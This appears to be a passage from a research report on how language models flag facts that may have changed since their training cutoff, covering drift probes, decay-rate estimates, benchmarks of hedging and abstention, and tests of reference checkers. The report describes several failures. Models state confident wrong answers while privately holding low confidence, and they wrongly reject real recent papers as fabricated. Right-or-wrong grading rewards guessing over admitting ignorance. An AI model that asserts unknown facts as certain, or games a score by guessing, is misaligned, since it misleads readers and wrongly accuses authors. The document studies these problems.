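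Changing the year in a question can expose some errors that repeating the same question misses. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) report in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* that a Mistral-7B model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, then gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. An answer that stays the same whatever the year probably reflects how famous the person is. But a model that knows the papacy well would pass this test by naming John Paul II for 1990 and Francis for 2020, even if it wrongly named Francis for 2026.

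### A probe trained to detect change

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, a preprint from May 2026, Elbadry and colleagues trained probes to detect facts that have changed since a model's cutoff. The study used six small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. The researchers took 1,342 facts from the public database Wikidata about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. From these they made 3,511 questions, each about a particular year between 2010 and 2026. Wikidata records when each holder started and left, so software could compare every answer with the full list of holders.

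The study distinguishes five states of knowledge. The examples and counts are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the earliest cutoff:

| Name in the study | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | The model's answer | Example | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The correct holder | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney | 279 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) | 130 |
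| Stale-recall | Yes | A holder who had left before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) | 190 |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) | 165 |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on the list | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) | 864 |

Francis would count as an "obsolete-current" answer because he was still Pope when the training data ended. The study's "stale-recall" category covers only people who had already left by then, so its figures are for predecessors like Tuchel. Obsolete-current answers made up 7% to 21% of the wrong answers about changed facts, depending on the model, and invented answers made up 52% to 86%. Small models asked about minor football clubs often haven't firmly learned an answer.

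The probe is a weighted sum of activations, converted to a number between 0 and 1:

*ŷ* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

Here **h** is the list of activations in one layer at the first word of the answer, **w** and *b* are the weights and constant learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A high value means the fact has probably changed.

A probe could score well on this task just by reading the year in the question, because no fact can have changed if the question is about a year before the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained and tested the probe only on questions about later years, which lowered its AUROC by 0.07 on average. They also kept the facts used for testing out of the training set. AUROC here is the probability that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one. It ranged from 0.83 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.95 for Llama-2, while methods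 based on confidence or correctness stayed close to chance:

| Method | Mean AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on correctness | 0.53 |
| SEP, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.57 |
| A SAPLMA-style probe retrained to detect change | 0.82 |
| The study's own probe | 0.89 |

Retraining the SAPLMA-style probe raised its score from 0.53 to 0.82, so most of the gain comes from what a probe is trained to predict rather than from its design.

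An AUROC of 0.89 would be good enough for a useful tag. If the scores of changed and unchanged facts follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between their peaks would catch about 81% of the changed facts and wrongly tag about 19% of the others. If 20 of 100 claims were outdated, about half of the tagged claims would be outdated, compared with about 6% of the untagged ones.

Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish answers that name a predecessor from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. Software could use such a probe to decide when to add a date, since a date doesn't help if the answer is invented. But some of these results rest on very few cases. Qwen-2.5, for example, gave only 18 predecessor answers.

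### Whether confidence is blind to change

Elbadry and colleagues conclude that any method based on confidence or correctness is unable "by construction" to detect drift. A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the direction for drift is nearly perpendicular to those for correctness and uncertainty. But unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the angle alone is weak evidence.

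They also removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrained the drift probe, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.001. But the same procedure made correctness and uncertainty look almost independent of each other, even though their scores are clearly correlated in all six models. Because the procedure missed that correlation, it can't rule out a connection between drift and correctness or uncertainty.

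The study's entropy figures show that confidence is somewhat informative about outdated answers. Mean entropy was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for answers naming a predecessor and 2.93 for invented answers. About 31% of the predecessor answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer. That figure would be about 50% if entropy did not help tell the two groups apart.

These figures are compatible with the near-chance AUROC, because the models also got many unchanged facts wrong. Llama-2 gave 1,611 further wrong answers about unchanged facts, which fall outside the five states. A check for uncertain answers flags errors about changed and unchanged facts alike, so it can't separate the two. It can still catch some outdated answers. Entropy caught 45% of the predecessor answers at the threshold that Elbadry and colleagues chose.

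### What the probe can be reading

A model can't contain a record of events after its training data ended. Elbadry and colleagues argue that the probe nevertheless depends on what the model has learned, and they tested this with pairs of models with different cutoffs. Llama-2's data ends in September 2022 and Llama-3.1's in December 2023, so a coach appointed in early 2023 is new only to Llama-2. Both models received the same question, and each model's own probe scored it. Across twelve pairs, the probability that the model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score was between 0.975 and 0.998.

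The wording is the same for both models, but 2023 is late for Llama-2 and early for Llama-3.1. A probe that had learned only which years are late for its model could therefore produce much the same result. The largest comparison also used 985 questions. The fifth of the data held back for testing would normally contain fewer, so the probes had probably been trained on some of the facts.

Text from before the cutoff may also contain signs that a change is coming. By September 2022, news reports showed that Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, could not run for another consecutive term, that the state would elect his successor in November, and that Josh Shapiro was the Democratic candidate. A probe on Llama-2 could detect that "Wolf" was a risky answer for 2024 without any record of Shapiro's victory. Likewise, text from mid-2024 would show that Pope Francis was 87.

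An experiment in the study supports this explanation. Elbadry and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between predecessor answers and correct ones, then added this direction to the activations while the model was answering. In all five models tested, the outdated name became less likely relative to the current holder's name. They conclude that the direction reflects competition between possible holders rather than staleness. Removing it changed few or no answers, so the models seem to make little use of this information.

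The probe may also detect how often a kind of fact changes. *MuLan* (2024) compared changeable facts with permanent ones and found that models were generally less accurate and less confident on the changeable ones. A classifier could also tell the two kinds apart fairly easily from the models' activations. A drift probe could therefore have learned that clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. Testing it on facts absent from its training doesn't rule this out, because those facts belong to the same four kinds. The drift probe study didn't include a method that uses only the kind of fact and the year, so it is unclear how much the activations add.

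If the probe mostly estimates risk in this way, it could support a tag such as "this may have changed" but not "this has changed". It would also tend to miss changes that earlier text gave no sign of, such as a sudden resignation.

Elbadry and colleagues state that using the drift signal instead of uncertainty to decide when to look something up requires fewer lookups and gives comparable accuracy, but they report no experiment or figures for this claim. The probe also needs labelled examples of changed facts and access to activations, which outside users of closed models don't have. It is an open question whether the probe would work on much larger models or on gradual changes, such as a shift in scientific opinion.

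### Tagging by how fast a kind of fact changes

Software can also estimate the risk without looking inside the model, from the kind of fact and the time since the cutoff. The simplest assumption is that a fact which still holds is equally likely to change in any short interval, however long it has already lasted. If λ is this rate of change and *S* is the share of facts that still hold at time *t*, then

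d*S*/d*t* = −λ*S*, which gives *S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*).

The share that has changed is therefore 1 − exp(−λ*t*). Under this assumption, the mean duration of a fact is 1/λ. For an office that people hold for four years on average, λ is 0.25 per year. After 18 months, the share that has changed is

1 − exp(−0.25 × 1.5) ≈ 0.31.

If a model's answers about such offices were 90% accurate at the cutoff, their accuracy would fall to about 0.90 × 0.69, or 62%. This assumes the model was equally accurate on facts that changed and facts that didn't. It also ignores the rare cases in which a former holder returns.

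The risk depends heavily on the kind of fact:

| Mean duration of the fact | Changed after 6 months | Changed after 18 months | Changed after 3 years | Time until 10% have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 39% | 78% | 95% | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 4 years | 12% | 31% | 53% | 5 months |
| 20 years | 2% | 7% | 14% | 25 months |

A developer who wants to tag every claim with at least a 10% risk of having changed could use the last column as a rule. This rule would tag few long-lasting facts soon after the cutoff. Time should be counted from when the model's good coverage ends. If that was half a year before the stated cutoff, the risk for the four-year office 18 months after the stated cutoff rises from 31% to 39%.

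The method gives every fact of the same kind the same risk. If 100 answers about four-year offices all carry the tag "31% likely to have changed" and the tag is perfectly calibrated, 69 of the facts will still hold, but the reader won't know which. A probe that detected signs that a particular fact would change, such as an officeholder's term limit, could help separate the outdated facts from the current ones.

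The table also shows why the year was still a useful clue in the drift study, even among questions about years after the cutoff. If facts last four years on average, 22% of them have changed one year after the cutoff and 53% after three years.

### Where a constant rate fails

The assumption of a constant rate fails for offices filled by scheduled elections. With a four-year mean, the formula gives a 31% risk that the US president changes over any 18 months. The period from July 2024 to January 2026 includes a presidential election and an inauguration, but only death, resignation or removal could have changed the answer between February 2025 and August 2026, when neither was scheduled. Using a calendar of elections and term limits would give a much better estimate of the risk.

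The formula is more accurate for a large group of offices whose terms end at different times. If every term lasts exactly four years, 37.5% of terms end within any 18 months, though fewer offices actually change hands because some incumbents are re-elected. An estimate of 31% could be reasonable for the group but far off for each office in it.

An average can also hide large differences between facts. Suppose that half the coaches in a league stay for six months on average and half for seven and a half years. The average of the two is again four years, but after 18 months the share of clubs with a new coach would be

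½(1 − exp(−3)) + ½(1 − exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.57.

This is nearly twice the 31% that the formula gives with a single rate. Narrower categories would reduce the error, but each needs enough past cases to estimate its rate.

For other facts, the rate of change varies with circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same until the next ones. Inflation figures may need more frequent checks in a period of economic instability. Medical advice raises another difficulty because it may change gradually, with no single date like the one on which a governor takes office. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) warns that models can give harmful advice when they have memorised recommendations that later research has superseded.

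### Whether models can judge how soon an answer will change

Software that uses these rates has to decide which kind of fact each claim contains. It could ask a model, since judging that coaches change often doesn't require knowing who the latest coach is. Benchmarks for this skill grew out of tests of whether models give up-to-date answers. FreshQA, from 2023, has 600 questions. It labels 453 of them as having a true premise, and the rest assume something false. *It's High Time*, a 2025 survey of time-dependent questions by Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, lists FreshQA among the few such benchmarks that are updated periodically.

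In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) tested the judgement directly with RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions. Its twelve classes give the time until an answer is likely to change, from "within an hour" to "never". They call a question stationary if its class is always the same and non-stationary if its class depends on the circumstances. The question about the Olympic medal table is non-stationary, as are 1,121 of the questions in RecencyQA.

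The reference labels come mainly from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which classified each question 13 times. Its most frequent choice became the label. Six graduate students then checked 240 questions, with three students labelling each one. Their majority choice matched the dataset's label 76% of the time and was within one class of it 81% of the time. A model's score on the benchmark therefore partly measures agreement with Llama 3.3.

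With a few examples in its prompt, Gemma 3 27B, the best of the six models tested, chose the reference class for 52% of the questions and was within one class for 79%. These models can roughly predict which answers last longer, but an error of one class can still matter for a tag. If a model puts a fact with a mean duration of 20 years in a class with a mean of four, the estimated risk that the fact has changed after 18 months rises from 7% to 31%.

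Gemma had much more trouble when the correct class depended on the context. Piryani and colleagues gave it the same non-stationary questions in two contexts, each with its own correct class. It chose the right class 47% of the time in one context and 45% in the other, but got both right for only 15% of the questions. If success in one context had been unrelated to success in the other, it would have got both right for about 21%. Gemma seems to have favoured one class for a question even when the context made another class correct.

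Context even lowered the accuracy of some models on stationary questions, where it should have made no difference. A developer could instead keep a table of rates, election dates and term limits outside the model, and let software combine it with the current date. That would avoid some of these errors, but someone would have to update the table, and the software would still have to match each claim to the right entry.

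## Whether models mark what they cannot know, by default and when told to

Software that combines election dates with today's date can add a recency tag regardless of what the model writes. Most chatbot users have no such software and see only the model's own wording. Whether that wording includes a warning about recent events depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Telling the model to be careful can help, but it may also make the model disclaim things it knows.

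### What models write by default

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested default behaviour with EHQ-3000, a set of 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer from memory. It has four types of question, with 750 of each:

- events after the model's cutoff, in politics, science and technology, sport, world affairs and economics;
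- people, organisations, places, concepts and works that the team invented;
- real but obscure facts;
- values that the team removed from a short document supplied with the question.

All the events happened after every tested model's cutoff, so all 750 questions count for every model. In August 2026 the team put the questions to 14 models without web search and discarded any response for which the provider reported extended reasoning. This excluded some newer Gemini models, whose reasoning the team could not turn off.

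Software then gave each answer one of four labels, which the team's software page, *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026), describes in plain terms. An abstention declines to answer. A hedge gives an answer and explicitly marks it as uncertain. All other answers are unqualified, and are either correct or wrong. If *A*, *H*, *C* and *W* are the numbers of abstentions, hedges, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong answers among *n* answers, the two main scores are

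restraint = (*A* + *H*) / *n*,

avoidance of false assertions = 1 − *W* / *n*.

The second score exceeds the first by exactly *C* / *n*. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, scored 73.7% for restraint and 84.0% for avoiding false assertions. It therefore gave unqualified correct answers to 10.3% of the questions and unqualified wrong ones to the remaining 16.0%. The same subtraction for other models gives these shares, over all four types of question:

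| Model | Abstained or hedged | Unqualified and correct | Unqualified and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% |
| Average of all 14 models | 53% | 7% | 40% |

Models did best on the questions with a document, where they usually noticed that the value was missing. The published figures imply that on the other three types together, they abstained or hedged only about 40% of the time and gave unqualified wrong answers about half the time. On the post-cutoff events alone, 4.8% of answers were unqualified and correct, and some of these may have been lucky guesses or predictable from earlier news.

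Across the 14 models, performance on post-cutoff events had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on invented people and places, and 0.82 with performance on obscure facts. One explanation is that a cautious model holds back whenever a name or event is unfamiliar, without working out whether the event is too recent for its training data. This would be enough to avoid a false answer, but not to write a useful recency tag, which has to tell the reader that the event may be too recent for the model to know about.

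Şenol and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each an older and a newer one from the same family. The newer model scored higher in every pair on a composite of restraint, false assertions and calibration, by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four improvements out of four are too few to be statistically significant. The newer models may also have had an easier test, because their training data ended closer to the events.

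### Where the automatic labels go wrong

The labelling software follows fixed rules and is poor at recognising hedges. Two people labelled a sample of 560 answers, 40 from each model, without knowing which model had written which answer. The paper's corresponding author later settled their 25 disagreements, with some help from AI. Şenol and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 between the two people, but only 0.41 between the software and the settled human labels. The software's kappa rose to 0.67 when abstentions and hedges were treated as one category, and correct and wrong answers as another.

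The software therefore can't measure how often a model tags an answer instead of refusing to give one. The difference matters a lot to readers because "probably Francis, but check for a later election" gives them a name to check, unlike "I don't know".

The errors also made the models look less careful than they were. In the sample, the software underestimated the rate of restraint by 14 percentage points and overestimated the rate of unqualified wrong answers by 15. If the full set has the same errors, models showed restraint on about 67% of the questions rather than 53%, and gave unqualified wrong answers to about 25% rather than 40%.

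The software undercounted restraint by about 6 points for the four Claude models and about 17 for the other ten, a difference of 11.6 points before rounding. On the automatic labels, the Claude models showed restraint on 82% of questions and the others on 41%. Correcting both figures narrows the gap from 41 points to about 29. The Claude models still took the top four places when the team recomputed its composite score from the human labels, so their lead is probably real but smaller than it appears from the automatic labels. Şenol and colleagues looked for the difference in undercounting only after they had seen the results, and the sample has just 40 answers from each model.

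A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of comparable questions about events before the cutoff. A model that replied "I don't know" to all 3,000 questions would score 100% on both measures. The team checked for this on the questions with a document by restoring the missing values in 259 documents and asking again. The models answered 99.2% correctly, so they weren't simply refusing. The team ran no such check for recent events, so Claude 4.5 Haiku, which abstained or hedged most often, may also disclaim many older events that it knows, as GPT-5 did with older figures on the American economy in FinDendro.

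### Doubts that appear only when someone asks

After each answer, the team sent a second message asking how confident the model was, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4-mini abstained or hedged less than any other model except GPT-4o mini, but its confidence figures for its unqualified answers were the second most accurate in the group. Only about 12% of those answers were correct. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 37 points, so its average confidence was at most 49%, even though it had written the answers as plain statements.

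This suggests that models omit some tags even when they can detect that a claim is uncertain. One likely cause is that common tests and training methods give no credit for expressing uncertainty. A developer could work around this by asking the model for a confidence figure in a second, hidden message and adding it to the answer as a tag. GPT-5.4-mini's figures were still far too high, so the developer would need to correct the tag before readers could rely on it.

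The same experiment shows that such a number can mislead. The message told models to report 0 if they declined to answer, but half of the models did so in at most about 36% of their abstentions. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly reported figures such as 95% or 98% instead. Şenol and colleagues think these models may have been stating their confidence in the decision to abstain. A program that read "95%" as the chance of a correct answer would mistake an abstention for a confident answer, so a structured tag needs to specify which claim its number applies to.

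### Calling real recent things false

When a model wrongly denies that a recent event happened, it claims too little knowledge of the world, whereas an unqualified false answer about a recent event claims too much. Both errors are made with the same misplaced certainty. In January 2026, ChatGPT told WIRED that US forces had not captured Nicolás Maduro, treating the event's absence from its training data as proof that it had not happened.

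Whether such an absence means anything depends on the date. Let *R* mean that a report is real, *F* that it is fabricated, and *U* that it is unfamiliar to the model. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*R* | *U*) / *P*(*F* | *U*) = [*P*(*R*) / *P*(*F*)] × [*P*(*U* | *R*) / *P*(*U* | *F*)].

Suppose that real and fabricated reports are equally common, and that fabricated ones are always unfamiliar to the model. If 90% of real events from before the cutoff are familiar to it, then 10% of real reports from that period are unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar report has about a 9% chance of being real. After the cutoff, real reports are as unfamiliar as fabricated ones, so an unfamiliar report has a 50% chance of being real. A model that applies the same rule to both periods will reject true reports from after the cutoff with unjustified confidence.

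*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured this error on the task of checking references in scientific papers. Conferences have begun to screen submissions for references that a language model invented, and a false alarm means wrongly accusing an author of citing a paper that doesn't exist. The study gave models a reference's authors, title, venue and year and asked whether the reference was valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The models had no access to search or databases in this test. The main set contains papers from 2021 to 2023. A second set contains references to 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fabricated references.

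| Model | Real papers from 2021–2023 called hallucinated | Real papers from 2024–2025 called hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55% | 89% |

Eight of the twelve models wrongly rejected about 60% or more of the real recent papers. They also caught more of the fabricated ones, but only because they rejected nearly everything. GPT-5.1 caught 96% of the fabrications in the second set, up from 84% in the main set, but about three in five of the references it rejected were real. Two thirds of the references in the second set were real, so a checker that accepted every unfamiliar recent paper would have made fewer mistakes.

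Splitting the results by publication year shows the effect of the cutoff more directly. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, called 56% of the real papers from 2024 or earlier hallucinated, and 99% of those from 2025. For GPT-5.4, whose data runs to August 2025, the figures were 28% and 57%. The later cutoff therefore helped a great deal, but GPT-5.4 still rejected more than a quarter of the papers from 2024 or earlier, which its training data could have included. Many real papers are obscure, and a model can fail to recognise them whatever their date.

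The two Claude models had the latest cutoffs in the main comparison, so they may have done well simply because the papers were in their training data. Kim and colleagues tried to separate memory from caution by giving models only the title and year of 150 real recent papers and asking for the authors and venue. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted as real 84% of the papers it could not recall in this way, so it does not seem to treat every unfamiliar paper as invented. Sonnet 4.6 relied more on recognition. This evidence is weak because a model may recognise a paper without being able to list its authors. A test with papers the models had certainly never seen would be more convincing.

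Database access did not stop models from treating missing information as a sign that a reference was fake. When Kim and colleagues let models look up each reference in several catalogues, the models tended to reject it as soon as one catalogue returned no match. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected the older papers about 3.4 times as often as before. No catalogue lists every paper, and some take weeks or months to add new ones, so a missing entry is weak evidence, much like a model's failure to recall a paper. Kim and colleagues recommend rejecting a reference only if several catalogues lack it or its details conflict with the record, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

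### What developers and users tell models to do

Developers can write rules about uncertainty into the guidelines they train a model to follow, or into the system prompt. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, examined documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had published by early 2025. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to express uncertainty where appropriate, state their assumptions when guessing, and use a tool when they needed more information. In Anthropic's documents for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Clark and colleagues found little specific guidance on how to hedge. This is weak evidence about how Anthropic trained the model, because the main document was a model card, which reports tests and features rather than setting rules.

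Telling a model to express uncertainty does little to flag outdated facts, because the model often recalls them confidently. An instruction that targets them would have to refer to time, for instance by requiring a date on every answer about an office-holder, however confident the model is.

Users write their own instructions, and many copy them from one another. Clark and colleagues collected 128 examples from Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Claude. They call the practice "prompt sharing folklore" because people pass on prompts they trust because of who posted them, without relying on evidence that they work. The products the researchers examined offered no way to check whether a model had followed an instruction about uncertainty or sources.

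One of these instructions tells ChatGPT to reply "I don't know" to anything beyond its "knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". It made sense for GPT-3.5, which had that cutoff. A user who kept it after moving to a newer model would be giving the model an outdated cutoff and telling it to answer "I don't know" about several years of events covered by its training data. Software could avoid this problem by inserting the current model's cutoff into the system prompt.

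Other users instead ask for fewer caveats. Clark and colleagues found that the most common idea behind the shared prompts was that models have bad habits that users must suppress, above all hedging and refusals. The prompts include instructions to skip disclaimers about the model's expertise and to avoid qualifiers. Someone who uses such a prompt to get rid of empty caveats could also lose a useful warning about a recent event.

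Asking a model in general terms to be modest may do little. *Doctor Fry's test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an informal trial in which leading models gave misleading answers about one man's cricketing record. The author then asked for "epistemic humility" and no unsubstantiated claims, but found this relatively ineffective. The trial used a single question, which was not about a recent event, so it shows only that such a request can fail.

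### A reminder about the cutoff, tested

Kim and colleagues tested an instruction about the cutoff by adding a short note to the prompt of four reference checkers and changing nothing else. The note said that the model's training data has a cutoff. It told the model not to guess, and to answer "uncertain" if the reference might be later than that data or if the model could not recall the paper with confidence. It gave neither the date of the cutoff nor today's date.

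With the note, the rate of false accusations against recent papers fell from 75.9% to zero for GPT-5.1 and from 80.9% to zero for Qwen3-235B. But the study computes this rate only over the references on which a model gave a verdict, and there were too few of those to show how well either model can tell real papers from fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of the 448 recent references, which leaves about 25 verdicts, some of them on fabricated references. Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" for 99.8%, which leaves one verdict.

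Counting all 300 real recent papers is fairer. The study doesn't break down the "uncertain" answers by whether the reference was real, so the figures below assume that each model used the word equally often for real and fabricated ones. They also leave out the few "uncertain" answers that models gave without the note.

| Of 300 real recent papers (estimates) | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
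|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the note: wrongly rejected | 228 | 243 | 178 | 56 |
| Without the note: accepted | 72 | 57 | 122 | 244 |
| With the note: wrongly rejected | 0 | 0 | 114 | 15 |
| With the note: accepted | 17 | 1 | 128 | 138 |
| With the note: uncertain | 283 | 299 | 58 | 147 |

For GPT-5.1, the note replaced 228 false accusations with "uncertain", which clearly helps the wrongly accused authors, but it also replaced 55 of the 72 correct acceptances. For Sonnet 4.6, which made far fewer mistakes without the note, it removed about 41 false accusations and 106 correct acceptances. The note gave neither model any information about the papers. It only made both models give fewer verdicts, and someone still has to check every paper marked "uncertain".

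A useful warning also has to leave older papers alone. Kim and colleagues tested this with 150 references from 2021 to 2023, a period that all four models' training data covered. The last column below shows what the answers would mean in a reference list in which one paper in five is recent:

| Model with the note | "Uncertain" on recent references | "Uncertain" on older references | Share of "uncertain" answers that fall on recent references |
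|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 95.3% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 52.7% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.9% | 8.7% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.2% | 0.7% | 87% |

An "uncertain" from Qwen3-235B is almost no evidence that a reference is recent, because 20% of the references are recent anyway. One from GPT-5.1 is only slightly more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more selective than Sonnet 4.6 by this measure, although Kim and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.6 as the only model that became uncertain selectively. But Gemini used the word so rarely that it still rejected 47% of the real recent papers on which it gave a verdict. Sonnet 4.6 offered the best compromise of the four, though it gave a verdict on only about half of the recent references.

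The wording of the note may partly explain the many "uncertain" answers about older papers. Models were told to answer "uncertain" whenever they could not confidently recall a paper, whatever its date. Half of the 150 older references were fabricated, so no model could have recalled them. GPT-5.1's 52.7% could therefore include many answers that followed the instruction exactly. A note that mentioned only the date might have produced fewer "uncertain" answers about older references, but the study didn't test one.

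Each reference also includes a year, which the note did not use. A few lines of software could compare that year with the model's cutoff and mark every later reference as unverifiable from memory, without relying on the model to judge its own knowledge. This check would miss fabricated references with an old date and papers from the months in which the model's coverage thins out. It also wouldn't work for the many ordinary questions that contain no year.

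The size of the effect also depends on details that a developer may not control. In a separate trial with four models and 150 references, Kim and colleagues compared four wordings of the basic prompt. Changing the wording moved a model's rate of false accusations by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the ranking of the models. They also repeated their main test of Claude Opus 4.7 in September 2026, four months after the first run, with the same prompt and settings. Its rate of false accusations on the older papers had risen from 7% to 15%, and the share of fabrications it caught from 75% to 91%. The service behind a model's name can change without notice, so a developer who relies on an instruction needs to keep testing it.

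### Choosing between missed errors and needless warnings

Every instruction of this kind moves a model along the same trade-off. A more cautious model leaves fewer errors unmarked and marks more claims that are correct. Where to stop depends on what each mistake costs. Let *M* be the cost of leaving a wrong claim untagged, *N* the cost of tagging a correct one, and *p* the chance that the claim is wrong. Tagging the claim is worthwhile if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*N*, which means if

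*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

If a missed error is as bad as nine needless tags, the threshold for tagging a claim is a 10% chance that it is wrong. For a claim about the dose of a medicine, a missed error might be as bad as 99 needless tags, and a developer would then tag anything with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. In a casual chat about football, a missed error might be only as bad as one needless tag, which puts the threshold at 50%, so a single instruction for all subjects can't suit all three cases.

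The models in HALLMARK show the trade-off with real error rates. Take 1,000 references from the period that the models know best, and suppose that 2% are fabricated, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference:

| Of 1,000 references, 20 of them fabricated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications caught | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Fabrications missed | 10 | 2 | 3 |
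| Real papers wrongly rejected | 49 | 158 | 403 |

Sonnet 4.6 catches about nine more fabricated references than Gemini 2.5 Pro but wrongly flags about 109 more genuine ones, or roughly 12 for each extra fabrication it catches. A conference should prefer it only if missing one fabricated reference is worse than checking 12 genuine ones. GPT-5.1 catches fewer fabrications than Sonnet 4.6 and wrongly flags more genuine references, so Sonnet 4.6 is the better choice of the two here however a conference weighs those errors. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, only about one in six flagged references is fabricated, because genuine references are much more common.

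The balance is much worse for recent papers. At GPT-5.1's rates on papers from 2024 and 2025, it would catch 19 of the 20 fabrications but wrongly reject 744 of the 980 real papers. A reviewer checking the references it rejected would find one fabrication in every 40.

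## Training models to mark uncertain claims

Telling a model to be careful makes it leave fewer errors unmarked but add more needless warnings. Training could reduce both problems by teaching the model which of its claims are doubtful. Ordinary training mostly fails to teach this, and the usual way of grading answers may be why models such as GPT-5.4-mini report low confidence only when asked.

### Why guessing pays

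Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If *q* is the chance that the model's best answer is right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *q* is above zero. This also holds for a model with a search tool when the search finds nothing useful.

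Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing correctly on each of the others. One abstains on those 30 questions and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and scores 76, but makes 24 false statements. A developer who chooses between them by score will choose the model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with invented details.

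Their proof is about abstention, whereas a tagged response still gives an answer. A grader who checks only the name would give "Francis, as of mid-2024" the same mark as "Francis", so the tag would not affect the score. A tag can lower the score when developers train on people's preferences between answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the same bias.

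### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to name a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to penalise errors accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *q*, the model's chance of being right, exceeds the threshold *t*, so the model gains by answering only in that case. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guesser in the example now scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the model that abstains still scores 70.

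Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state its confidence threshold, because otherwise a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be. They want the penalty added to the main tests that developers already compete on, since a separate test of honesty is easy to ignore.

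The same rule could train a model to tag uncertain answers. If a tagged answer earned 0 points whether right or wrong, the best policy would be to tag every answer whose chance of being right is below *t*. But the model would then have no incentive to improve its tagged answers. The reward for stated confidence, described below, avoids this problem by having the model give its confidence as a number.

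### Putting dates on the training text

A developer can also change how a model first learns its facts, well before the training stage that uses rewards. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) put the year of publication in front of each piece of training text, as in "year: 2014". Without dates, a model trained on text that says Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid and text that says he plays for Juventus has to split probability between the two clubs. With dates, it can learn that the first was true in 2012 and the second in 2019.

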